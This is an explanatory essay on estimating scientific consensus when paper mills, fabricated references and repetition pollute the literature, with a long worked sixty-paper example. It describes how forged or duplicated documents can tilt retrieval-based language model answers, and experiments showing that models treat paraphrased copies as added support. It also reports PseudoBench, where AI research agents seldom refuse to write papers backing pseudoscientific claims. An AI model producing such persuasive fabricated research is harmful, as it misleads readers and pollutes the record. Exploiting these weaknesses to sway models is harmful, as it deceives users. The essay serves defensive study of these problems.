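# Estimating scientific consensus when the literature contains fabricated papers

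## Why counting papers fails when papers can be manufactured

The Journalist's Resource, a site for reporters, defines scientific consensus as the collective position that scientists in a field have taken on a question, based on their interpretation of the available evidence. Most people who want to know that position cannot judge the evidence themselves, so they look for something they can count. The usual shortcut is document count, which is the share of papers bearing on a claim that assert it, with each paper counted once. A language model that answers a scientific question from a set of documents can end up doing something close to this, even if nobody designed it to.

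Counting papers works fairly well as long as each paper requires a study, but it fails once papers become easy to produce. Paper mills are businesses that produce fabricated or worthless papers and sell authorship on them, and their output goes into the same databases as everyone else's. The result is a polluted literature, a body of papers in which an unknown share is fabricated, duplicated or otherwise uninformative.

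### Three quantities under one word

People use "consensus" for three different quantities: the share of qualified experts who accept a claim, the share of papers that support it, and the probability that it is true. In a healthy field these tend to move together, so confusing them does little harm, but they sometimes diverge. In the 1920s most geologists rejected J Harlen Bretz's argument that catastrophic floods had carved the landscape of eastern Washington, and Bretz was right. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) reviews a list of similar cases. It accepts Bretz's but finds the astrophysicist Chandrasekhar's weaker, since his colleagues hardly shunned him.

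The direct way to estimate the expert share is to ask the experts. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, had local academics at 30 institutions in 12 countries email their colleagues a ten-second survey with one statement and a five-point scale of agreement. They invited 20,085 scientists and got 6,807 answers. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) puts the response rate at 33.9% and calls it the highest ever for a large global survey of scientists. The team chose an uncontentious statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, because they wanted to test the method first. Wording can still ruin such a survey. Coda Story reports that when Vickers trialled an earlier question about the colour of grass,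 his colleagues argued over whether grass has a colour at all, and the data were nearly worthless.

Deciding who counts as an expert is harder. Vickers and colleagues looked for a clear university affiliation and a doctorate or its equivalent, and sorted people into five broad fields instead of picking out specialists. They argue that narrow panels are small, invite self-selection, and let sceptics say that somebody picked the members to get the answer. The drawback of a broad panel is that many respondents have never worked on the question.

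### Counting abstracts, and the quarrel over it

The share of papers is easier to measure because the papers already exist. The best-known count is by Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. The team searched the Web of Science for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944 abstracts. Two volunteers, who saw only the title and abstract, rated each one on a seven-step scale from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit rejection. The team counted 3,896 endorsements, 78 rejections, 40 statements of uncertainty, and 7,930 abstracts (about two-thirds) that took no position. The famous 97.1% is the share of endorsements among the 4,014 abstracts that took a position.

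To check whether the majority of papers really took no position, the team emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers from the full text. About 1,200 replied, covering 2,142 papers. Volunteers who read only the abstracts had found no clear position in 62.5% of those papers. The authors said the same of only 35.5%, and 97.2% of the papers they rated as taking a position endorsed the consensus. So most of the missing positions came from reading abstracts alone, and from the habit of not restating what a field considers settled. The 14% response rate is a weakness, but Cook (2013), in *The Consensus Project self-rating data now available*, fairly contrasts the survey with the blog post his critics were citing, which had asked seven scientists.

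Critics objected to both the rating process and the choice of denominator. Richard Tol, in *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), wrote that the team had not tested for systematic differences between raters, had left many abstracts unaccounted for, and had not explained how it kept the raters independent of one another. Rating did require judgment, and the two raters initially disagreed about endorsement for 33% of abstracts. A much more hostile critique, reposted by Ikon London Magazine, gets the consensus down to 0.3% by accepting only abstracts that explicitly blame humans for more than half of recent warming, while keeping those that state no position in the denominator. That figure measures how often abstracts make one specific statement, which is a poor guide to what researchers think.

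The coding rule matters a great deal, even among people who agree. The historian Naomi Oreskes had earlier put endorsement at 75% of papers from 1993 to 2003, because she assumed that papers on the impacts and mitigation of warming implicitly accept its cause. Cook and colleagues coded nearly the same set under a stricter rule and got 28%. Neither found any rejections, so the near-absence of opposing papers holds under either rule. The defenders' best argument is that different methods agree. *24 errors*, the Cook team's reply to Tol, compares the abstract count with a survey of earth scientists and an analysis of public statements, all three near 97%. It also quotes Tol as having very little reason to doubt that the consensus is correct. None of these objections concerned forged papers, and everyone in the dispute assumed that a paper was the work of the people named on it.

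Researchers can also estimate consensus from citations, without reading abstracts. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) mapped papers as points and citations as links, then looked for communities, which are clusters of papers that cite one another more than they cite the rest. Modularity measures how sharply a network splits into communities, compared with what chance would produce given how many links each paper has. If the split becomes less pronounced over the years, they infer that the dispute is closing. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), they describe climate research as a spiral, in which answers quickly lead to new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions, while research on autism and vaccines stays flat, with scientists answering critics from outside the field.

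The method is attractive because no expert has to judge anything. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that it treats missing citations as disagreement and every citation as friendly, when some authors cite a paper to attack it. Shwed and Bearman replied that sorting friendly from hostile citations would bring back the expert judgement they had set out to avoid. Modularity may also change for reasons other than a shift in scientific opinion. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of HIV/AIDS research, found that modularity dropped sharply in both of the journals it covered after discipline-like labels appeared on their articles. At best, the method measures the degree of dispute, not which side is ahead.

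Nobody can poll or count their way to the probability that a claim is true. It has to come from an argument about what each piece of evidence would look like if the claim were true and if it were false. In odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Here LR, the likelihood ratio of a paper, is the chance of seeing its result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The simple product holds only when the papers' errors are independent. A mill that would report a positive result whether or not the claim is true produces papers with a ratio of exactly 1, which raise the document count without changing the odds. H. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, seems to have this third quantity in mind when he asks people to speak of "convergence" instead of consensus. According to *'Scientific Consensus'* (Dinerstein, 2025), he means agreement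 that builds up across studies, disciplines and data, rather than a show of hands.

### One party, many names

In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence in a system by posing as many separate participants. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers share storage and work. These networks guard against bad machines through redundancy. A user puts the same file on several machines, so one of them can fail or return false data without much harm. Douceur distinguishes the entity (the actual machine or its owner) from the identity (the name it appears under). If one entity can present many identities, a user who picks five "different" machines may have picked the same one five times. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not fix this, since early fakes can vouch for later ones. Douceur concludes that without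 a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

Science leans on redundancy too. Ten papers are more convincing than one because a reader supposes that ten sets of people looked. Forgery can enter at each level a reader might count or rely on:

| What the reader sees | What the reader assumes | How one party can supply many |
|---|---|---|
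| Paper | Somebody did a separate study | Fill in a template, or write up the same data again |
| Author | This person did the work | Sell the authorship, or invent the name |
| Reviewer | An independent expert read the manuscript | Control the email account behind the reviewer's name |
| Journal | Editors turn bad work away | Found a journal, or recruit its editors |

The lower rows are worse than they look, because reviewers and journals vouch for the papers. Konjevod, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes the general point that anyone who can create counterfeit identities can also create reputations for them.

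The analogy needs care in one respect, because a mill's customers are usually real people at real universities. A check that forty author teams exist and have never met would pass all forty, even though a single business is behind the papers. In the expert survey, by contrast, Vickers and colleagues gave each invited scientist a token good for one vote, so the universities' staff lists served as Douceur's certifying authority. Papers have no comparable authority. The permanent identifier that a publisher registers for an article certifies that the document exists, not that anyone ran the trial.

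### Where false weight comes from

Paper mills earn their money from authors who need publications, and they don't care which claim wins. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, writes in *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026) of thousands of suspect articles a year. The mills' output is large, but they produce papers wherever a template is easy to fill. They adapt to whatever gets manuscripts rejected and have no reason to study how later readers weigh evidence.

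Campaigns aim to make a particular claim win. In 1991, according to Cook and colleagues, the Western Fuels Association spent $510,000 on a campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Its key strategy was to use dissenting scientists as spokesmen, which creates the appearance of a live debate without forged studies. A campaign with the same aim today could order fabricated papers instead, and would have good reason to find out how its audience weighs papers and tailor the forgeries to match.

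Even without any cheating, reviews, textbooks and follow-up papers can repeat a finding until it seems to have many supports when it has only one. Hu gives the example of a trial of omega-3 supplements in chronic lung disease, which was retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Eleven years later, authors were still citing it favourably in more than 100 works, almost none of which mentioned the retraction. Most of the people repeating the result presumably did so in good faith.

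Computer scientists designed Sybil defences to stop an adversary much like a campaign, one who wants to control the outcome and will do anything the system's rules permit. The defences are therefore stricter than necessary against a paper mill. They are mostly irrelevant to honest repetition, which involves no adversary and often makes the dependence between papers easy to see.

In *Here's Your Evidence*, Efstratiou and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far repetition alone can tilt the apparent balance. They collected 25,300 COVID-19 preprints and 1.24 million tweets mentioning them. For each of four topics, they randomly sampled 200 preprints and judged from the abstracts whether each agreed with official guidance or went against it ("contrarian"). They defined scientific consensus as a share of papers and compared it with the share of tweets from contrarian users.

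| Topic | Contrarian papers | Tweets from contrarian users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 4.2% | 45.4% | 10.75 |
| Limiting transmission | 6.5% | 21.7% | 3.32 |
| Dangers of COVID-19 | 5.8% | 29.6% | 5.10 |
| Drug treatments | 23.8% | 51.3% | 2.15 |

Someone who judged vaccine science by its traffic on Twitter would have seen a field split nearly down the middle. A few papers accounted for much of that traffic, and half of the 20 most-mentioned vaccine preprints were contrarian. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, since it held when the team kept only preprints that later passed peer review. Its size is less certain, because between 14% and 29% of each sample was too unclear to classify, so the 4.2% rests on six or seven papers. The tweet column also depends on who was tweeting, so a vaccine opponent quoting a pro-vaccine paper out of context counts as contrarian. Efstratiou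 and colleagues found several papers that were used this way. *Selective and Deceptive Citation in the Construction of Dueling Consensuses* (Beers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar process for masks, in which communicators cited selectively to build two opposed consensuses.

These studies suggest going back to the papers and ignoring the chatter, which only works if the papers are sound. Hu's essay is about what happens when they aren't. He defines "synthetic consensus" as a state in which a claim seems credible mainly because it has been repeated, aggregated and recursively reproduced, and not because it has been independently validated with evidence. He sets three conditions for it: people reuse the claim without re-examining the evidence, the claim appears across several layers (papers, reviews, textbooks, databases, AI systems), and each reuse makes it look more legitimate.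 He attributes this to three forces: retracted claims persist, paper mills keep supplying fabricated papers, and language models restate the literature in text that later models and authors draw on.

This is an opinion essay from someone at a large publisher, with no measurements of its own, and its three conditions don't yet pick out the bad cases because many true claims also meet them. Boston University uses the double helix to illustrate what sociologists call a black box, a result so settled that researchers build on it without re-examining the evidence. It is also in the textbooks. The difference between such claims and the bad cases is whether independent people ever checked the original result. Hu says much the same in a reply to a reader, that independent verification is the test for both consensus and dissent.

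### Two routes into a model's answer

Manufactured papers can influence an AI model's answers through its training data. Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts an enormous collection of text well. If a claim appears in forty papers, and again in the summaries and press releases about them, each appearance affects the parameters. The trained model contains no record of which documents led to which belief, so a retraction does not change the model until someone retrains or otherwise corrects it.

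The other route is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question and gives the best matches to the model, which then writes its answer from them. Retraction is easier to handle here, because an operator can delete or flag a retracted paper. But the model receives only a handful of papers, so it matters whose papers those are. How models behave when those papers are forged has to be tested by experiment.

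### Sixty papers on a supplement

A hypothetical literature lets us try different remedies on the same case. Suppose sixty papers address whether a supplement lowers blood pressure, and in fact it does not.

| Block | Papers | Who is behind them | In highly ranked journals | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest trials, null | 9 | 6 groups | 3 | Nobody cites one group's 2 papers; 4 papers from two other groups cite mainly one another |
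| A, honest trials, positive | 3 | 2 groups | 1 | Nothing unusual |
| B, survey analyses, positive | 8 | 8 groups, all using one public survey | 2 | Nothing unusual |
| C, fabricated, positive | 40 | One mill, which sold them to 40 unconnected author teams | 10 | The other 30 cite one another heavily; honest papers cite the mill's papers three times |

The eight groups in block A have no connection with one another. Outside teams have retested two of the honest trials, and they confirmed the null result but not the positive one. Chance and small samples are enough to explain the three positive trials. Block B consists of eight honest analyses of the same survey, so if people who take the supplement also exercise more, all eight inherit the same error. Block C comes from an ordinary paper mill. The example doesn't include a campaign, whose organizers could have arranged their forty papers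 differently if they knew the rule in use.

Counting papers gives 51 positive out of 60, or 85% support for a false claim. A reader who knew which block each paper belonged to would start from block A, where 3 of 12 trials and 2 of 8 groups are positive, or 25% by either count. Real readers don't see block labels. A weighting scheme gives papers unequal influence according to some signal of reliability, and in this example a good one should move the estimate from 85% towards 25% using only what an outsider can observe.

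If a literature has n papers, p of them positive, a forger must add (s·n − p) / (1 − s) positive papers to raise the positive share to s. Starting from the twelve honest trials, 6 extra papers are enough for an even split and 48 give 85%. Larger literatures are harder to flood. In the climate count of Cook and colleagues, a forger would have needed 3,778 additional rejecting abstracts to bring endorsement down to half. Narrow questions with a dozen honest studies are more vulnerable, and most questions about particular supplements, genes or drugs are narrow.

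Calculating a probability instead of the share of positive papers makes the error worse if every paper is still treated as an independent honest trial. If an honest trial comes out positive 80% of the time when the supplement works and 25% when it doesn't, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 and a null result about 0.27. With even prior odds, the twelve honest trials alone give odds of roughly 4,500 to 1 against the supplement. Treating all sixty papers as independent honest trials gives odds of about 4 × 10²⁰ to 1 in its favour.

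Retrieval can also leave out the null trials entirely. If a system fetched ten of the sixty papers at random, it would miss every null trial about one time in six. With five papers, the chance rises to 43%. These figures are only a baseline, because real search tools rank papers by how well they match the question. A model that received no null trials would have no sign from its documents that anyone had found the supplement useless.

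## Surveys that screen the literature for fabricated papers

In the sixty-paper example, a mill produced two-thirds of the papers. Surveys of real literatures mostly find a smaller share, but their figures are less precise than the decimal places suggest. Researchers can't take a random sample of papers and establish which of the studies took place, so they count signs that mills tend to leave, such as stock phrasing, a reused image or a DNA sequence that doesn't match its label.

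*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from paper mills, and reports from journals that put the share of submissions between 2% and 46%. The share should be higher among submissions than among published papers, because editors reject some mill papers and mills send one manuscript to several journals at once.

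### A text screen of 2.6 million cancer papers

In their own study, published in the BMJ, Scancar and colleagues suspected that paper mills reuse templates, even for titles and abstracts, and change only the specialist terms. To test this, they trained BERT, a fairly small language model, to distinguish mill papers from genuine ones. The mill papers were 2,202 cancer papers that Retraction Watch, a non-profit group that records retractions, had tagged "Paper Mill". The other 2,202 papers were presumably genuine. About a third of these came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, another third came from four elite journals, and most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan. The model scores each sentence in a paper's title and abstract and flags the paper based on the average.

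The study's headline figure of 91% is accuracy, the share of all test papers that the model sorted correctly (502 of 551). Sensitivity, the share of mill papers it caught, was 87% (239 of 276). The model wrongly flagged 12 of 275 presumed genuine papers, a false-positive rate of 4.4%. On a second test set, whose mill papers came from lists kept by image-integrity experts, it again caught 87% and wrongly flagged 27 of 3,100, or 0.9%.

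The team then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The share flagged each year rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to just over 15% in the early 2020s. It passed 10% in 2022 even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor. A flag means that a paper reads like retracted paper-mill papers, and Scancar and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish misconduct.

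### From flags to fabricated papers

Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are fabricated, and a screen correctly classifies 91% of the fabricated papers and 91% of the genuine ones. It flags 91 fabricated papers and 81 genuine ones, so only 53% of the 172 flagged papers are fabricated.

The cancer screen does better than this because it makes fewer mistakes on honest papers. If p is the share of papers that are fabricated, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then:

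flagged share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Dividing the first term by the total gives the share of flagged papers that are fabricated. Solving for p gives an estimate, based on the observed flag rate, of the share of all screened papers that are fabricated.

| Error rates assumed | Share of flags that are correct, if 3% of papers are fabricated | Share of flags that are correct, if 10% are fabricated | Pollution implied by a 9.87% flag rate |
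|---|---|---|---|
| Right 91% of the time on both kinds | 24% | 53% | 1.1% |
| First test set (87% caught, 4.4% false positives) | 38% | 69% | 6.7% |
| Second test set (87% caught, 0.9% false positives) | 76% | 92% | 10.4% |

Scancar and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 9.83% to 9.90% for the flag rate. This covers only sampling error, which is tiny in a corpus this size. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate matters far more. They estimate that about 30% of flags would be wrong if a tenth of the papers were fabricated, which matches the first test set.

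The tests probably overstate the model's accuracy. Papers from elite journals and Nordic universities are easy to tell apart from mill output, and the tests contained few harder cases, such as honest but formulaic papers from busy provincial hospitals. But the model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s and 2% of American papers over the whole period, so its false-positive rate in those groups can't be higher than that, even if every flag was wrong. The lower rate therefore looks plausible for older papers and American papers, but it may not hold for recent papers from countries where mills have many customers.

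### Wrong sequences and reused images

Experiments that detect a gene or switch it off use short strings of DNA or RNA. Papers often print these sequences, so a reader can look up which gene each one matches. If a sequence doesn't match the gene named in the text, the experiment can't have worked as described. Such a mismatch is harder to explain away than phrasing. In 2017 Byrne and Labbé reported striking similarities among papers on switching off single genes in human cancer cells, and checking printed sequences has since become an established way to find suspect papers.

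Honest authors also make such mistakes, so a wrong sequence is only grounds for suspicion. Scancar and colleagues tested their model on 873 cancer papers in which other teams had found wrong or unverifiable sequences or cell lines. The model flagged 72% of them from the titles and abstracts alone. This is good evidence that the flags are related to real problems in the papers, although some of the agreement may arise because both flagged text and these errors are common in gene research from China.

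Images can be screened in a similar way. The review *How to fight fake papers* lists an automated search that found signs of manipulation in 6% of biomedical articles, and in 22% of those with pictures of gel electrophoresis, a technique for separating molecules by size. People outside mills manipulate images too, so these figures are not estimates of mill output. Neither check would help much with the supplement, since a report of a blood-pressure trial doesn't need to include gene sequences or gels.

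### Growth, brokers and retractions

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, compiled 32,786 suspected mill papers from experts' lists. They found that the number of such papers doubles every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers and 15 years for all publications. At that rate, mill output would grow a hundredfold in a decade. However, the lists include only papers that someone caught, and the team concedes that changes in detection effort can produce spurious trends. The cancer screen applied one rule to every year, and the share of papers it flagged rose about fifteenfold over some twenty years. That is much slower, even allowing for the growth of the literature, so better detection may well explain part of the faster rate in the experts' lists.

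The team also followed the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a broker that places manuscripts in journals. ARDA's website lists the journals in which it can guarantee publication, and archived copies show that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a large citation database, later dropped a third of the ARDA journals it had covered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. ARDA removed a group of the dropped journals from its list and added new ones. Brokers like ARDA depend on bribed editors or on journals that a paper mill has taken over.

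Retraction counts are the easiest figures to find, but they reflect how much publishers have done to find and retract fabricated papers. After Wiley acquired the publisher Hindawi, it retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers in two years. The total jumped because one company investigated its back catalogue, regardless of how many papers mills were producing at the time. Richardson and colleagues found that journals now publish most retraction notices in batches of more than ten. A journal with no retractions may have published no fabricated papers, or it may never have checked for them.

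Publishers have yet to retract most suspected fabricated papers. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers that shared duplicated images, which implies that the studies did not happen as described. Publishers had retracted only 34.1% of them. In cancer research, Scancar and colleagues could find 2,270 retracted mill papers. Even if a third of their model's flags are wrong, those retractions cover little more than 1% of the fabricated papers. If publishers retracted 34% of the mill papers in the sixty-paper example, support for the supplement would fall only from 85% to 80%.

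*Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identifies 17 systematic reviews (reviews that gather the studies on a question by a stated method) that each cited at least three paper mill papers. One of these reviews cited 13 retracted mill papers. A US federal rule published in January 2023 cited another of the reviews.

### References to papers that do not exist

Fabricated references need separate treatment because a genuine study can contain them. An author can run a real trial, ask a chatbot for background literature and paste in references it invented. A paper mill can also fabricate a trial and cite only real papers.

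In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to the Lancet, Topaz and colleagues (2026) searched about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 for fabricated references. They found 4,046 in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The Lancet audit reports a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of flagged references really were fabricated. Three reviewers measured this on 500 entries, with only moderate agreement. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the system missed.

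Topaz and colleagues may have missed many fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that they verified 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references in the papers. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argued that the most blatant fakes are probably among the rest, which lacked working identifiers. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, complained that the letter gave too little detail about its methods.

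In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the total number of non-existent references without judging individual ones. They tried to match 111 million references, from three preprint collections and a sample of journal articles, against scholarly databases and then Google Scholar. Some references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in the journal articles and 1.91% in SSRN, a social-science preprint collection. Projecting the trend to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025.

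Zhao and colleagues estimate that journal articles in PubMed Central, the archive from which Topaz and colleagues also drew their papers, contained 8,140 non-existent citations in August 2025 alone. That is twice as many as the Lancet audit found in three years. The audit's miss rate is unknown and could explain much of the gap. The excess method can also overestimate, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would count as fabrication. Both studies date the sharp rise to mid-2024, so the trend is more certain than the number of non-existent citations.

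Smaller studies report similar results. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all the papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference, half of them from the most recent conference. References that software can't find are often just mistyped. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, started with 464 candidate references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated after conservative checking by hand.

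Two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued in a commentary on the Lancet audit that any paper containing a fabricated reference should be retracted. Topaz told Retraction Watch that this makes sense when the references are central to the conclusions, and gave the example of a paper in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be invented. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, many of them probably honest mistakes. Topaz's view is better for estimating whether a supplement works, because an invented background citation doesn't change a trial's measurements. A heavy penalty would also fall more heavily on authors who have published less. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cite non-existent work had 62% fewer earlier papers on arXiv than matched authors.

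Publication does little to remove non-existent citations. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with the journal versions and found that 85.3% of the non-existent citations remained.

### Research agents that write the paper

Mills used templates because writing by hand is slow. AI agents that run a research project from plan to manuscript remove that constraint. *PseudoBench* (2026) tests whether such agents will write papers supporting pseudoscientific claims. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two universities collected 200 such claims, including designs for perpetual motion machines. They gave each claim to seven agent systems, along with some supposed evidence, and asked for a complete research paper supporting it.

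The agents refused outright in only 0% to 4% of cases, and a further 1.5% to 13.4% of the reports rejected the claim or removed most of its substance. The average time per paper ranged from three and a half to fourteen minutes. The best "resistance" score was 27.4%. This score is 100 minus the average of three scores, for writing quality, loyalty to the claim and persuasiveness, so it should not be read as a refusal rate. Good writing lowers it, so even a flawlessly written refutation could score at most 67%.

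The instructions also biased the agents towards supporting the claims. When the researchers reran one agent, OpenAI's Codex, with neutral wording, the share of reports that rejected the claim rose from 7% to 48.5%, though the rest still supported it. The agents abandoned claims that looked like ordinary physics or engineering less often than mystical or mathematical ones. The researchers didn't test anything like a fabricated supplement trial, but one would look even more ordinary, so refusals would probably be rare.

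*PseudoBench* does not estimate how many such papers reach journals, but it suggests that checking for fabricated references is a poor way to catch them. Codex produced about one suspect reference for every five papers, so most of its papers would pass such a check.

### Screening the sixty papers

Suppose a text screen catches 36 of the 40 mill papers in the sixty-paper example and wrongly drops one null trial. Of the 23 papers left, 15 are positive, or 65%, which is well below the original 85% but still far from the 25% among the honest trials. Most of the remaining error comes from the eight honest analyses of the same survey, which even a perfect screen for fabrication would keep. Such a screen would leave 11 positive papers out of 20, or 55%.

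Weighting each paper by the probability that it is genuine is less crude than dropping every flagged paper, but it can give a poor estimate if the assumed share of fabricated papers is wrong. With the error rates from the cancer model's first test set and an assumed fabricated share of 10%, a flagged paper has a 31% chance of being genuine. The 36 flagged mill papers together then count as much as 11 genuine ones, and the positive share comes out at 76%. But the screen flagged 37 of the 60 papers, which by the earlier formula implies that about 70% are fabricated. With that figure, the positive share falls to 67%, about the same as when flagged papers are dropped. A weighting scheme therefore has to estimate the fabricated share separately for each question, and a narrow question may have too few papers to do it well.

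These calculations also assume that the screen misses mill papers at random. One mill's forty papers may share a template, in which case a screen will catch nearly all of them or almost none, depending on whether it can detect that template. Scancar and colleagues found signs of such clustering. Papers from 2014 and 2015 made up 8% of their test papers but a quarter of the mill papers that the model missed. If a screen missed all forty and still dropped the one null trial, support for the supplement would rise to 86%.

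### How screens age, and whom their mistakes hurt

Researchers train a text screen on mill papers that have already been exposed. Retractions often come years after publication, so these examples are out of date from the start. In the cancer study, the number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have pushed back, that mills may have switched to new templates with the help of AI, or that PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers. The number of flagged papers can't show whether fabrication declined or the screen became worse at detecting it.

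The team has kept the model and its code private, and the three journals now trying it don't tell authors about flags, so that mills can't adjust their templates. This secrecy helps against a mill that learns only from rejections, but it helps less once a language model can phrase every manuscript afresh, because there may be no shared template for the screen to find. Retraining the screen to recognise machine-written prose would not solve this, since honest authors also use language models to write.

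False flags probably affect honest authors in China the most. The cancer model flagged 36% of Chinese papers, but the Chinese papers among its training controls all came from four elite journals, so the tests provide almost no evidence about its false-positive rate on ordinary Chinese research. A rate of 1% would imply that about 40% of Chinese cancer papers come from mills, while a rate of 30% would imply about 10%.

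Of the mill papers that the model missed, 90% had first authors in China, compared with 47% of test papers overall. Scancar and colleagues take some reassurance from this, but it doesn't show that the model is less likely to flag papers by Chinese authors. Half of the test papers were controls, few of which had first authors in China, so around nine in ten of all the mill papers must have had them.

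Wrongly discarding honest papers can also distort the estimate. The model flagged 22% of gastric cancer papers, the highest share for any cancer, and gastric cancer is particularly common in China. A screen that is too harsh on Chinese papers would remove much of the evidence produced by the people who see the most patients. At the three journals, editors look more closely at a flagged manuscript and reject it only if they find serious problems by other means. An AI system that dropped flagged papers automatically would skip this check.

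## Experiments on how language models weigh repeated and fabricated evidence

Screening for fabricated papers only helps if a later step uses the results, and many systems that use retrieval-augmented generation have no such step. If the model weighed claims by counting documents, forty papers from one paper mill would count forty times. Researchers have tested whether models do this by giving them controlled sets of documents and recording which changes alter the answer. They found that counting documents describes the models' behavior poorly. When claims conflict, adding a second copy of a text can affect a model's answer far more than adding a second source, and sometimes a single document is enough to change the answer.

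### Paraphrases against distinct documents

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. It includes 15,058 passages from web pages, about nine per question and roughly balanced between yes and no. The models were given only the text of each passage, without its web address or date. When given every passage on a question, the four models tested chose the answer most passages supported 68% to 73% of the time. Counting passages would give that answer every time, apart from ties.

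In the main experiment, Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents and then added up to ten documents that all argued for the opposite answer. In one version, the documents were distinct passages. In the other, they were all another language model's rewordings of a single passage.

| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Answers changed by paraphrases of one document | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrased |
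|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns are averages over the questions where the answer changed. For Llama, distinct documents worked better than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases worked better at larger numbers. Naphade concludes that models "conflate repetition with consensus".

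The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The percentages are based on 200 questions, so a gap of six or seven points could arise by chance in any one model. Because all four models were tested on the same questions, their results aren't independent. The wording in an appendix to the same paper is more cautious: paraphrases often match or approach the power of distinct evidence. The early lead of distinct documents is also hard to interpret. It appears with only one document, when neither version contains any repetition, so it must come from something else, perhaps detail lost in the rewording.

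Naphade also tested the models after first showing them one document on each side. The models then changed their answers less often and needed more documents to do so. Further paraphrases lost much of their effect on Llama and distinct documents lost less, though paraphrases still worked better in some tests of the smaller models. This version is more realistic for the supplement, since ten papers drawn at random would usually include a null trial.

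Asking a model which papers it relied on is of little help. Naphade asked Llama to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama was right on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine documents.

### A second source or a second copy

When a second paper agrees with the first, it adds a source and also repeats the claim in the text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the effects of these two changes in 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to pick one value. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have learned the answer from their training data.

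Their measure of source preference is the change in an answer's probability when sources appear:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The team averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first table. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

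The team then tested one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways. The last column gives the average change in source preference compared with when each source had one table.

| Support for the social media claim | Sources | Copies of the table | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own identical table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
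| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

Showing the models the same table twice from the same source moved them by 30 points. Attributing the second copy to a different account added only about four more points. In both two-copy conditions, all 13 models favoured the social media claim over the government one.

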